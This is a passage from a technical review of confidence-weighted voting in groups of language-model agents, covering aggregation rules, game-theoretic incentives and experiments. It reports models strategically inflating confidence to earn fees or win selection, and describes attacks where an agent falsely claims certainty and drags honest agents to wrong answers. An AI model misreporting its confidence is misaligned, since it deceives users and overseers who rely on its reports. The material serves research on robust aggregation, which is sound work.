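| Log-odds, no cap | 99.0% | 60.0% |
| Log-odds, cap at 0.9 | 98.5% | 64.4% |
| Log-odds, cap at 0.8 | 96.4% | 70.1% |
| Plain majority | 82.5% | 75.3% |

Without a cap, the twelfth agent decides every vote. If it reported its true 0.6, the group would be right 75.3% of the time, so its false claim lowers accuracy by about 15 points. A cap at 0.9 recovers only 4.4 of those points, but it does little harm when the claim is true, because the other eleven agents can outvote a correct expert only if at least nine of them are wrong. A cap at 0.8 recovers 10.1 points and lowers accuracy by 2.6 points when the claim is true. In this group, a cap at 0.8 is better than no cap if more than about one in five claims of 0.99 is false.

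There is also a more general reason to keep weights low. In numerical examples from *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022), overestimating a voter's accuracy tends to hurt a weighted vote more than underestimating it. A voter with a high estimate sways many decisions, so an error in its weight can affect more outcomes.

An aggregator can also discard extreme reports instead of shrinking them. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) studies groups in which some experts are truthful and others try to mislead. If the loss is the absolute error, the best aggregator is a truncated mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. But in more general settings, where experts have more freedom in what they report, even the optimal aggregator is vulnerable.

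### Which agents have a reason to inflate

Whether an agent should inflate its confidence depends on its goal. Bai and colleagues use an example with four voters whose accuracies are 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose the three strongest report honestly, the aggregator uses log-odds weights without a cap, and the weakest can report any confidence.

| Weakest agent's claim | Group adopts its answer | Group is right |
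|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.63 | 56.9% | 84.5% |
| 0.64 to 0.75 | 64.7% | 83.9% |
| 0.76 to 0.83 | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.84 to 0.96 | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| 0.97 or more | 100% | 60.0% |

If the weakest agent reports its confidence honestly, it has no influence, because the result always matches the majority of the other three. A small exaggeration doesn't change this, but larger ones make its answer win more often and the group's answer correct less often. Bai and colleagues prove that the group's accuracy always changes in steps like these as one voter's estimated accuracy varies, and that it is highest on the step that includes the voter's true accuracy.

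An agent that wants the group to be right can therefore do no better than report 0.6, but one that wants its own answer adopted should claim at least 0.97. The first point holds for any optimal aggregator, because if all the agents report accurate beliefs, the aggregator picks the most probable answer given everything they know. If one report changes, the aggregator can only keep that answer or switch to one that is no more probable.

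*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) uses the fact that, in any game where everyone wants the same outcome, no member can improve the outcome by deviating from the group's best possible set of strategies. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) applies similar reasoning to committees whose members differ in ability. When the weights match the members' competence, it is rational for members with common preferences to vote for the option they think is best.

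This argument fails if the voting rule is not optimal, because agents who share a goal may then have reason to misreport their confidence. Austen-Smith and Banks show in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that sincere voting can be irrational even when all the voters want the right answer. The same problem arises when an aggregator adds up raw confidences. Suppose two agents vote "yes" with confidences of 0.95 and 0.55, and two vote "no" with 0.77 each. If these are their true accuracies and they err independently, "yes" is about twice as likely to be right, but "no" wins by 1.54 to 1.50. If the first agent knows the other reports, it can correct the mistake by claiming 1.0.

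Agents can also have goals of their own. In *The Confidence Game*, the agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent therefore has a reason to report high confidence even when it expects to fail, and a language model in that role often did.

### Confidence as cheap talk

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything and come with no way to enforce honesty. An agent's stated confidence is cheap talk when nobody scores it. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the main results from economics are that cheap talk can carry information if the sender and receiver have similar enough interests, but that there can also be a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information.

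*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model. A sender knows a number that the receiver needs, but would prefer the receiver to act on a different one. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. The messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

In a standard example of the model, the number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.1 too high, and each party's loss is proportional to the square of the estimate's distance from the value it wants. The sender can credibly reveal only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then estimates 0.65 for "above" and 0.15 for "below", the midpoints of the two intervals. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both,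 so it is indifferent between the two messages. Senders with higher numbers prefer the higher estimate, and those with lower numbers prefer the lower one. If the sender instead wanted the estimate to be 0.25 too high, it could not credibly reveal anything about the number.

An agent that wants its answer to win, whether or not it believes the answer is correct, will always report a confidence of 0.99 if that gets more weight than 0.6. If every agent in the group behaves this way, a report can carry information only if it gives the agent no extra influence, which makes it useless as a voting weight.

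Concern for reputation does not make an agent fully honest. *The Confidence Game* models an agent that may be honest or strategic and that meets the same user twice. If the user expected even strategic agents to report honestly, they would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

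### What happens when every agent claims certainty

If one agent gains influence by overclaiming, the others have a reason to do the same, even if they care only about accuracy. The common-interest argument for honesty therefore works only as long as the other agents are honest. In the four-agent example, the group is right 60% of the time when only the weakest agent claims 0.97. If the other three also claim 0.97, all the weights are equal and the group is right 80.2% of the time, with ties broken at random.

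By this point, the weighted vote has become a plain majority vote. If every agent claims 1.0, the same happens under a sum of confidences or ReConcile's step function, since each vote then has a weight of 1. Log-odds weighting needs a cap to handle claims of 1.0, and the capped version also gives these votes equal weight.

The highest-confidence and highest-mean rules produce a tie between all the answers the agents gave. Zheng and colleagues' rule then picks the answer with the most supporters. A rule that breaks ties at random is worse than a majority vote, because an answer with one supporter is as likely to win as an answer with ten.

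A group can therefore lose less accuracy when every agent overclaims than when only one does. The four-agent group's accuracy drops from 84.5% to 80.2% when everyone exaggerates, and to 60% when only the weakest agent does. In the experiments with honest agents, confidence weighting beat a majority vote by at most 5.2 points, in the 16-sample test by Zhang and colleagues, and by 1.9 points in ReConcile's test on StrategyQA. If overclaiming had reduced these groups to majority voting, they would have lost only those gains.

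Research on elections suggests that this collapse is not inevitable in small groups. According to *Overstating*, strategic voters exaggerate the strength of their preferences in large elections with several candidates, but need not do so when there are few voters. *Preference Intensity Representation* finds that in large elections, two rules that add up voters' scores lead to the same strategic results if they allow the same extreme ballots, even if one rule also offers more moderate options. This equivalence does not hold for small electorates. Most groups of language-model agents are small, but they usually vote on questions with a right answer, while these papers study preferences.

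A group may also give up detailed confidence reports. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) finds that committee members with conflicting preferences exaggerate their private information. Voting reduces that information to a few ranks, which loses detail but limits manipulation.

### Why an aggregator cannot fully correct for inflation

An aggregator can try to correct for inflation. If every agent adds 0.2 to its belief, for example, the aggregator can subtract 0.2 from a report of 0.8 to recover the original belief of 0.6. This fails when reports reach the top of the scale, because beliefs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 all become reports of 1.0, and no formula can recover the original beliefs from those reports.

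If those three beliefs are accurate and equally common, agents that report 1.0 are right about 90% of the time. The best single log-odds weight for them is 2.16. That weight is too high for the agent whose belief is 0.8, which should have 1.39, and less than half of the 4.60 that the agent whose belief is 0.99 should have.

The correction also penalizes honesty, because the aggregator would read an honest report of 0.7 as 0.5 and give that vote no weight. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds the same pressure in a model where senders can lie but are penalized for it. Nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and adjusts, so it would underestimate a sender who stopped. The receiver can still work out the exact position of senders at the lower end of the scale from their inflated reports, but those near the top send the same few messages.

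This loss of information comes from the upper limit of the scale. Kartik notes that with no upper limit, senders can reveal everything even if lying has only a small downside for them, because they can always make a higher claim. Log-odds have no upper limit, so an agent could in principle raise its claim from 0.99 to 0.999 and beyond. But an agent that gives a score out of 10, or a probability with two decimal places, soon reaches the maximum. The same limit is a problem for systems that pass on only the K most confident contributions.

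Correction is harder still when the aggregator does not know which agents inflate. Suppose half of the agents that report 0.99 are right 99% of the time and the other half are right 60% of the time. Together they are right 79.5% of the time, so each gets a log-odds weight of 1.36, almost the same as if reports were capped at 0.8. This weight is enough to outweigh three opponents at 0.6, whereas an honest expert should outweigh eleven. It is the best response to the reports, but it removes most of the expert's influence.

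*The Confidence Game* estimates that a language model's measured reporting pattern destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating tasks to it. By its estimate, about 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model inflated its reports, because the reports no longer contained the information the user needed.

In Kartik's model, reports approach the truth as the penalty for lying rises, and exaggeration becomes extreme as the penalty approaches zero. One penalty Kartik considers is the squared distance between the claim and the truth, which has the same form as the expected loss that the Brier score adds for misreporting. But if the scale has an upper limit and senders gain from appearing more confident, some senders near the top still give identical reports, however large the penalty.

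## Do language models inflate their confidence when it earns them influence?

Language models do inflate their confidence when it earns them influence, at least when the prompt spells out the reward. In one 2026 experiment, a model claimed a high chance of success on most of the tasks it expected to fail. In another, nearly every agent that was about to miss selection raised its reported confidence enough to be selected. Neither experiment involved voting, and together they cover only four models. A third study, from 2025, found that models grow more confident as they debate even when nothing rewards them for it, which makes reward-driven inflation harder to recognize.

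### A two-round game between an agent and a user

*The Confidence Game* describes a game with two rounds. In each round, a user has a task that is worth 1.00 if it gets done. The user can do it alone, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Some tasks are easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, and others are hard, with a 15% chance. The agent knows which kind it has and reports one of those two figures.

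Delegating an easy task leaves the user with 0.75 on average, compared with 0.50 for doing it alone. Delegating a hard task leaves only 0.05. The user should delegate when the chance of success is above 60%, so if the agent were honest, the user could decide from its reports alone.

But the agent may be strategic, meaning it cares only about its fees. It may also be more or less able. Easy tasks make up 80% of an able agent's tasks and 20% of a less able agent's. The user starts with a belief about the agent's honesty and ability and updates both after each round. The user finds out whether the agent can do a task only by delegating it, so when an agent reports low confidence and gets turned down, the user learns nothing about its performance.

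In the last round, a strategic agent no longer needs to protect its reputation, so it reports high confidence on every task if the user still trusts such reports. In the first round, reporting high confidence on a hard task earns the agent the fee, but it then fails 85% of the time and the user may not hire it again. If it honestly reports low confidence, it forgoes the fee but keeps the user's trust.

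Suppose the agent puts a weight of δ on the current fee and 1−δ on the next one. If a single failure would lose it the user's trust, bluffing on every hard task pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

This is true when δ is above 0.46, so an agent that cares little about the future should always bluff.

A more patient agent should still bluff on some of its hard tasks, since honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game. The share it bluffs on depends on the user's initial beliefs. Making the agent even more patient does not lower that share, but it does lead the user to forgive failures more often.

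A good reputation can make confidence inflation worse. If the user trusts the agent enough to overlook a failure, the agent's best strategy is to bluff on every hard task, however much it values the future.

### How often a real model bluffed

The researchers gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success on each task and described the model as strategic and able. The test covered 100 situations, pairing each of 25 combinations of the user's initial beliefs with each of four values of δ. In each situation, the model reported 20 times on an easy task and 20 times on a hard task.

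The model claimed high confidence on 56.0% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations. The theory also allows an agent to hide its good prospects in some circumstances, but the model almost never did.

The table shows how often the model bluffed on hard tasks, with the theoretical rate in brackets. The situations fall into three groups based on how much the user initially trusts the agent.

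| User's initial trust | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
| Lost after a failure | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| Too low to delegate | 38% (none) | 50% (none) | 46% (none) | 53% (none) |

When a failure would lose the agent the user's trust, the model behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Its bluffing rate was flat below δ = 0.46 and jumped above it. But the rate made the same jump when the agent's reputation was safe and the model had no reason to avoid bluffing at any value of δ. Only one of the four δ values tested was above 0.46, so the jump could come anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65.

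The model seems to have held back because it misjudged the user. Before choosing a report, it wrote down the payoff it expected from each option. When the user was certain to accept a high report, these estimates implied an average acceptance chance of only 68%. When the next fee was guaranteed, the model expected less than half of it. The model chose the report its own estimates favored 95% of the time when they favored one.

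The model gave its estimates and its report in the same reply, so the estimates may partly justify a choice it would have made anyway. But if the explanation is right, a model that understood the user better would bluff more.

### Bluffing on real questions

Real tasks don't come with a stated chance of success, so in a second test the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when simply asked for its answer and confidence, and once as the agent in the first round of the game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

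| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.061, while confidence rose by about 0.035. The researchers could not explain the fall in accuracy. They tried shortening the game prompt, lifting its limit on output length and removing the instruction to reason about the user, but accuracy fell by a similar amount each time.

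The game may have affected the model's reported confidence more than the small average rise suggests, because its plain confidence was already high, which left little room for an increase on most questions. When its plain confidence was below 0.6, its confidence in the game was 0.6 or higher 65% of the time. That figure is somewhat too high as a measure of bluffing, because answers picked for a low first report would tend to get a higher second one even without bluffing.

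The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell by half, which is the most damaging change for a voting system because weighting depends on that difference. The reported confidences also became much coarser. In the game, 56% of them were exactly 1.0, and 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% when the model answered plainly.

### What the bluffing would cost the user

Bluffing destroys an estimated 68% of the gains from delegation. This figure was calculated, without real users, by applying the model's measured bluffing rates to a hypothetical user who believes every report.

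For example, an able agent that is always strategic gets easy tasks 80% of the time. Delegating an easy task makes the user 0.25 better off than doing it alone, so honest reports would gain the user 0.20 per round. Delegating a hard task makes the user 0.45 worse off, so one successful bluff cancels the gain from almost two easy tasks.

At the measured rates, misreporting reduces the user's gain by about 0.054, or 27%, in the first round. The second-round calculation assumes that the agent bluffs on every hard task, which reduces the gain by 0.09, or 45%. Over both rounds, the user loses 36% of the gain. For a less able strategic agent, most of whose tasks are hard, the loss is 562% of the gain, so the user would be much better off with no agent. The 68% figure combines results for many mixtures of honest, strategic, able and less able agents.

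The 68% figure is rough. The experiment did not measure the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. The calculation also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt said it was less able, so this assumption overstates the loss. But the 68% comes from the version of the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and the highest loss from any version was 85%.

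These results all involve one agent dealing with one user. The agent has no rivals, and its report earns a fee, not a larger share of a vote. In a vote, other agents can cancel out one agent's inflated confidence, and that agent may not know how much confidence it needs to claim to win.

### Competing for two places

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to a vote because its agents compete. Six agents each propose material in answer to a web search query and report the probability that it is relevant. The system uses Top-K selection with K = 2, so it passes on only the two contributions with the highest reported confidence. Two agents run on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

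The experiment first fixes each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence. It then asks the same agent for a final confidence under three conditions. In the first, the agent reports again. In the second, it gets a benefit if the system selects it. The third adds a Brier score that rewards accurate reports. The agents have no tool for working out which report would benefit them most. Each condition covers 200 queries and 1,200 reports.

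An agent is "eligible" if its initial confidence was too low to earn one of the two places. The table shows how many eligible agents raised their reported confidence past the cutoff.

| Condition | Change in average confidence | Average distance from initial report | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral second report | 0 (baseline) | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
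| Reward for selection plus Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The neutral condition makes this a stronger test than a before-and-after comparison. Asking agents again with no reward changed their reported confidence by an average of 0.185, and without that baseline the change could be mistaken for strategy. But no eligible agent crossed the cutoff in the neutral condition, while almost all did when selection was rewarded.

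The cutoff must be the one set by the initial reports, because only two of the six agents can hold a place at once. When almost all the agents clear that cutoff, the places go to the two that report the highest confidence, with ties broken by a fixed order.

Adding the Brier score reduced the rise in confidence by about two-thirds, yet about half of the eligible agents still crossed. The other half were not necessarily following their best strategy, because selection was worth 1 point and misreporting can never add more than 1 point to the expected Brier loss. For example, an agent that believes 0.3 and reports 0.8 loses an expected 0.5² = 0.25 points to gain 1. The score was therefore too weak to make honest reporting the best strategy, which the paper's payment mechanism is designed to fix.

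The agents that stayed below the cutoff either were reluctant to exaggerate or had not worked out that exaggerating would benefit them. A follow-up test suggests the second explanation is true of at least some of them. When the agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report under the same scoring rule, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. The prompt also listed the other agents' reports, which makes the cutoff easy to find. As in the two-round game, some of the restraint seems to come from poor calculation and would disappear with better calculation.

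Even in this experiment, the agents compete to have their material passed on rather than vote on an answer, and a small increase in confidence can take an agent from no influence to full influence. In a vote that sums confidences, the same increase would add only a little weight. Agents may be less inclined to exaggerate in such a vote, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Confidence also rises without a reward

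Agents that debate before voting may become more confident for reasons unrelated to strategy. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debated six policy questions in pairs over three rounds. After each speech, both models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so accurate bets should average about 50.

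| Setting | Average first bet | Average last bet | Debates where both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Two copies, with public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

The models began overconfident and became more so as they read opposing arguments. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65, but their estimates varied much more. Each model bet after writing its latest speech but before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen more of its own case. This may explain part of the rise in confidence, although a careful forecaster would have allowed for it.

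If models were bluffing to intimidate their opponents, they should bet higher in public, where opponents could see their confidence, than in private. The first public and private bets were almost identical, at 63.5 and 64.1, which suggests that the overconfidence is mostly sincere.

However, the models with public bets may have known that their chance was exactly 50%. According to the main text they did not, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes this fact. If they did know, this comparison is not the right one, and their bets should be compared with the private bets of models that also knew, which averaged 50.0. The public bets would then be 13.5 points higher, which would be consistent with bluffing. Prasad and Nguyen also give two examples of models that admitted to betting strategically.

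A public bet did not give a model any influence over the result either, so the experiment could detect bluffing aimed at an opponent but not inflation that wins votes. The experiment is better evidence that debate itself raises confidence. In systems such as ReConcile, confidence may therefore rise during the discussion even if no agent is seeking influence.

### Did the prompts invite the inflation?

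Both of the experiments that rewarded high confidence explained the reward in the prompt. The prompt for the two-round game also told the model to maximize its payoff, described the model as strategic, and pointed out that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The 56% figure therefore applies to a model that has been given permission to bluff and a reason to do so. An ordinary voting prompt might say only that the system will combine several answers, and a model might not exaggerate in that case.

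The bluffing rate also varied so much with the prompt's wording that a single figure would mean little without the prompt that produced it. The same model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks across five versions of the prompt. The lowest rate came from the version that made it write down the expected payoff of each report, and the highest from one that did not say what the user was trying to achieve. The researchers discarded the results of a sixth version because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, even when that meant hiding a good chance of success.

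An agent could also have a reason to inflate its confidence when its prompt offers no payoff for doing so. *The Confidence Game* points out that training on human feedback can lead models to manipulate and flatter users without anyone designing them to. If people reward confident answers during training, a model could similarly learn to overstate its confidence. None of these experiments tests this.

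The direct evidence of inflation is also limited to gpt-oss-120b, two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and does not include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. More capable models might refuse to mislead, or they might be better at recognizing when misleading others would benefit them.

Another weakness is that the mathematics test and the six-agent test both use an agent's earlier report as a stand-in for its belief. Such reports can be poor guides to belief even when an agent has nothing to gain. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and found that they were most confident when they had fabricated the answer. A correct answer had higher confidence than a fabricated one in only 28% to 36% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. One of the families was Qwen3, which supplied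 four of the six agents in the selection test.

The comparison between conditions in that test is still valid, because the agents, their material and their evidence stayed the same while the reward changed. The extra 0.218 is therefore an effect of the reward, even if the initial reports were wrong. But the test cannot measure how far any agent's final report was from its belief. An agent whose initial report was too modest could raise it and end up closer to what it believes.

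## What does one falsely certain agent do to an honest group?

One agent that falsely claims certainty can sharply lower an honest group's accuracy if the other agents copy whoever is most confident. In a 2026 test, one such agent among seven cut the group's average accuracy on commonsense questions from 69.0% to 14.3%. The harm came before the vote, when honest agents swapped their right answers for the false one.

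Good calibration does not protect a group from a falsely certain agent. Agents that report their confidence accurately can be easier to overrule than agents that exaggerate. A better defense is for each agent to check the others' answers and ignore their stated confidence, but this takes many more model calls and depends on how well the agents can judge answers.

### CP-WBFT: copy first, then vote

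Zheng and colleagues designed CP-WBFT, the rule that failed in the 2026 test, for groups with faulty agents. BFT stands for "Byzantine fault tolerance". In distributed computing, a component with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including send false information to the others. Classical protocols, which give every component equal weight, work only if fewer than a third of the components are faulty. CP-WBFT is meant to tolerate a far larger share by giving confident agents more influence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any connected agent that reports higher confidence. The aggregator then picks the answer with the highest average confidence among the agents that now hold it.

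Confidence therefore counts twice, first in deciding who copies whom and then in deciding which answer wins.

The conference version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (2026), gives an example in which six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656. The lone agent is right, and its answer wins by 0.656 to 0.005. But the example averages the answers from before the copying step, when six agents still answer 18, whereas the formula averages the answers from after it, when those six should already have switched to 6.

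The two versions can pick different winners. If two agents back A with confidences of 1.0 and 0.5 and a third backs B with 0.8, copying first makes everyone adopt A, while averaging the original confidences for each answer gives B the win by 0.8 to 0.75. Neither version stops an agent that claims 1.0 for an answer no one else backs, unless an honest agent claims 1.0 too.

### The original tests had no liars

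Zheng and colleagues reported that CP-WBFT works even when six of seven agents are Byzantine. The table shows the agents' average accuracy before and after the procedure, when every agent could see all the others and stated its own confidence.

| Task | Faulty agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 6 of 7 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Math | 14 of 15 | 52.7% | 77.3% |
| Commonsense | 6 of 7 | 41.4% | 50.0% |
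| Safety | 6 of 7 | 25.7% | 30.0% |

The faulty agents in these tests were weak rather than dishonest. They were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, while the good agent was the stronger GPT-4o-mini, and the prompt asked every agent to assess its confidence honestly. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Under those conditions, following the most confident agent is reasonable if the strong model is also the more confident one.

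In the safety task, the prompt asked each agent how sure it was that it *should* answer the question, so a low number meant reluctance to answer rather than doubt about the answer. With confidence measured this way, accuracy barely rose in the fully connected group, and it fell from 17.1% to 4.3% when the agents could communicate only through one faulty agent at the center.

A version that estimated confidence from the models' internal states did much better. The group's final answer was right on every question in every network, even when only two of the seven agents held that answer at the end. But if two agents can decide the group's answer, two wrong agents could also outvote five right ones.

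### One attacker among seven

The paper that introduced Self-Anchored Consensus, a rival method, tested CP-WBFT against agents that lie about their confidence. Each attacker took an answer that a weak model had given to a different question and sent it with a confidence of 1.0. The attackers did not need to be persuasive, because CP-WBFT never checks whether an answer makes sense.

Most groups had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one attacker. The exception was HMMT-25, a set of math contest problems, where the group had four strong honest agents and three attackers. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy before and after CP-WBFT in fully connected groups.

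| Test | Strong model | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 81% to 50% | 23% to 49% |
| Commonsense | GPT-5 | 85% to 13% | 75% to 13% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 62% to 0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% to 10% | None in group |

The HMMT result is the strongest evidence against the rule. CP-WBFT scored 10%, even though all four honest agents solved every problem on their own. A plain majority vote on first answers would have scored 100%, because the four honest agents would have outvoted the three attackers every time.

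The samples are small, with 100 problems for MATH and 30 questions for the commonsense test. But the drops are much too large to be chance, and they appeared with both weak and strong models. In a larger test of small Qwen models on the 500 problems of MATH-500, the strong agents fell from 68% to 47%.

Connections between agents can spread both good and bad answers. In the original math test, average accuracy rose by 20 points when all the agents could see one another but by only 11 when they formed a chain. With an attacker present, full connection often made the damage worse. On the commonsense questions, strong agents ended at 13% accuracy in the fully connected group, compared with 23% and 39% in two networks with fewer links. On MATH, however, strong agents ended with higher accuracy in the fully connected group (50%) than in a network with random links (41%).

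### Why strong agents lose and weak ones can gain

On MATH, the attack lowered the strong agents' accuracy by 31 points and raised the weak agents' accuracy by 26. Average accuracy across the six honest agents fell from about 62% to 49%, which hides both changes.

This happens because agents copy the most confident answer they see. In a fully connected group, every agent sees the same confidence reports, so almost all of them end up with the same answer. Their final accuracy is the accuracy of the answer they copied, which is why strong and weak agents finished within a point of each other in all three tests that had both. A weak agent that was usually wrong gains whenever it copies a strong one, even if it copies the attacker on other questions. Copying can lower a strong agent's accuracy much more than it can raise it, because that agent was usually right already.

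Copying also removes the protection of a vote. Six honest agents can outvote one attacker only if they keep their own answers until the vote. Once they have copied the attacker's answer, even a plain majority vote would return it.

Under the published rule, an agent copies only a neighbor with strictly higher confidence, so an honest agent that reports 1.0 keeps its answer. If the experiment followed that rule, this probably explains why the GPT-4o-mini group still got about half of the problems right. It would also mean that the GPT-5.6-sol agents lost to the attackers because they usually reported less than 1.0, even though they were right every time.

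### Was it the false confidence or the wrong answers?

None of these tests shows how much of the loss comes from false confidence and how much from the wrong answers themselves. To separate the two, an experiment would have to send the same wrong answers twice, once with a confidence of 1.0 and once with a modest score. False confidence probably matters a great deal, since under the rule no agent would copy a wrong answer that came with a confidence of 0.2.

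A follow-up test on 30 MATH problems suggests that mistakes by honest agents contributed. It kept four strong agents and replaced the two weak honest agents with attackers, one at a time. The table shows how often the majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer in a fully connected group using CP-WBFT.

| Attackers | Weak honest agents | Honest majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36.7% |
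| 2 | 1 | 43.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 60.0% |

The group did better as attackers replaced weak agents. One attacker with a confidence of 1.0 is enough to control a vote, so a second may add little. Replacing a weak honest agent also removes the risk that it will mislead the group by being sure of a wrong answer. However, the first two rows differ by only two problems out of 30.

### When models choose whom to follow

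CP-WBFT tells agents to copy answers, whereas in an ordinary debate each model reads the other answers and decides whether to change its own. Having that choice gives limited protection, because models give up right answers easily. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measured how often a wrong answer in the prompt changed a model's own answer. A wrong answer from one named speaker changed it 51.3% of the time, and a wrong answer with no speaker changed it 91.6% of the time.

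Models that abandoned a right answer became sure of the wrong one, usually giving it a probability near 1. If a system lets agents talk and then weights their votes by confidence, a misled honest agent can look as certain as the attacker after the discussion, so lowering the attacker's weight no longer removes its answer from the vote. Rescaling the models' confidence did not restore the right answers, because the models now ranked the wrong answer first.

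However, a stated confidence of 1.0 may matter less in a free discussion than under CP-WBFT. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, studied groups of models that saw how many of their peers had chosen each answer and, in some cases, the peers' average confidence. Hiding the confidence did not change how often the groups settled on a wrong answer. The size of the majority did matter, and models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often with a unanimous wrong panel as with a mixed one.

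This suggests a lone attacker would do less harm if the honest agents could see that most of the group disagreed with it. But Hu's experiment does not test this directly, because its groups had no attacker that claimed certainty and its models were mostly small.

### Why good calibration can leave a group exposed

Even without copying, an honest group can lose to one falsely certain agent because its members report their confidence accurately. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with an accuracy of 0.7. A sixth agent always backs the wrong answer and claims a confidence of 0.99, which gives its vote a log-odds weight of 4.60. The table shows how the result depends on the confidence the honest agents report.

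| Each honest agent reports | Total if all five agree | Against 4.60 | How often the group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.03 | Lose | 0% |
| 0.7 (accurate) | 4.24 | Lose | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | Win | 52.8% |

With accurate reports, the five honest agents lose even when they all agree, so the attacker decides every question. If they understate their confidence and report 0.6, they lose by a wider margin. If they overstate it and report 0.9, they win whenever at least four of them are right. A plain majority vote with ties broken at random would do better still, and would be right 68.3% of the time. Without the attacker, the five would be right 83.7% of the time.

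The accurate group loses because the aggregator treats the sixth agent's claim of 0.99 as if it were as accurate as the group's own reports. The group's evidence is strong. If the sixth agent's vote carried no information, five agreeing agents with an accuracy of 0.7 would be right 98.6% of the time. If the claim of 0.99 were true, the aggregator should side with the sixth agent, who would be right in only 59% of such cases.

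When all five honest agents agreed, the falsely certain agent outvoted them only narrowly. They would have won if each had reported a confidence of 0.72 instead of 0.7, or if a sixth honest agent had agreed with them.

Shared overconfidence protects a group because it raises the total an attacker has to beat. Zhu and colleagues note that models may state high confidence even when they are wrong, so many groups of language models probably have this protection by accident. Recalibration removes it. If an aggregator corrects the five honest agents from 0.9 to their true 0.7 but has no past results to use in correcting the attacker, the attacker wins again.

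But the protection is poor. An attacker that can report more decimal places can win by claiming 0.99999, which outweighs all five agents at 0.9. Exaggeration by honest agents can also make them overrule a real expert. Suppose the agent that reports 0.99 really is that accurate, and three agents with an accuracy of 0.7 disagree with it. The expert is right in 89% of these cases. If the three report 0.7, their weights add up to 2.54 and the expert wins. If they report 0.9, their weights add up to 6.59 and they overrule the expert.

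Calibration is still useful, because without it the weights do not reflect which agents are likely to be right. But every voting agent has to be calibrated, because calibrating only the honest ones can let the falsely certain agent decide the vote.

### Self-Anchored Consensus: judge the answer, ignore the claim

Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) removes the sender's confidence from the procedure. Each agent that receives an answer scores it for itself. One round works like this:

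1. Each agent sends its current answer to the agents it is connected to.
2. Each receiver solves the problem on its own, compares the result with the answer it received, and gives that answer a score from 0 to 1. It scores its own current answer in the same way. If the program cannot read a score, it uses 0.5.
3. The receiver drops the lowest-scoring answers, up to a limit F, which is the number of bad neighbors the system is meant to withstand. In the groups of seven, F was 3.
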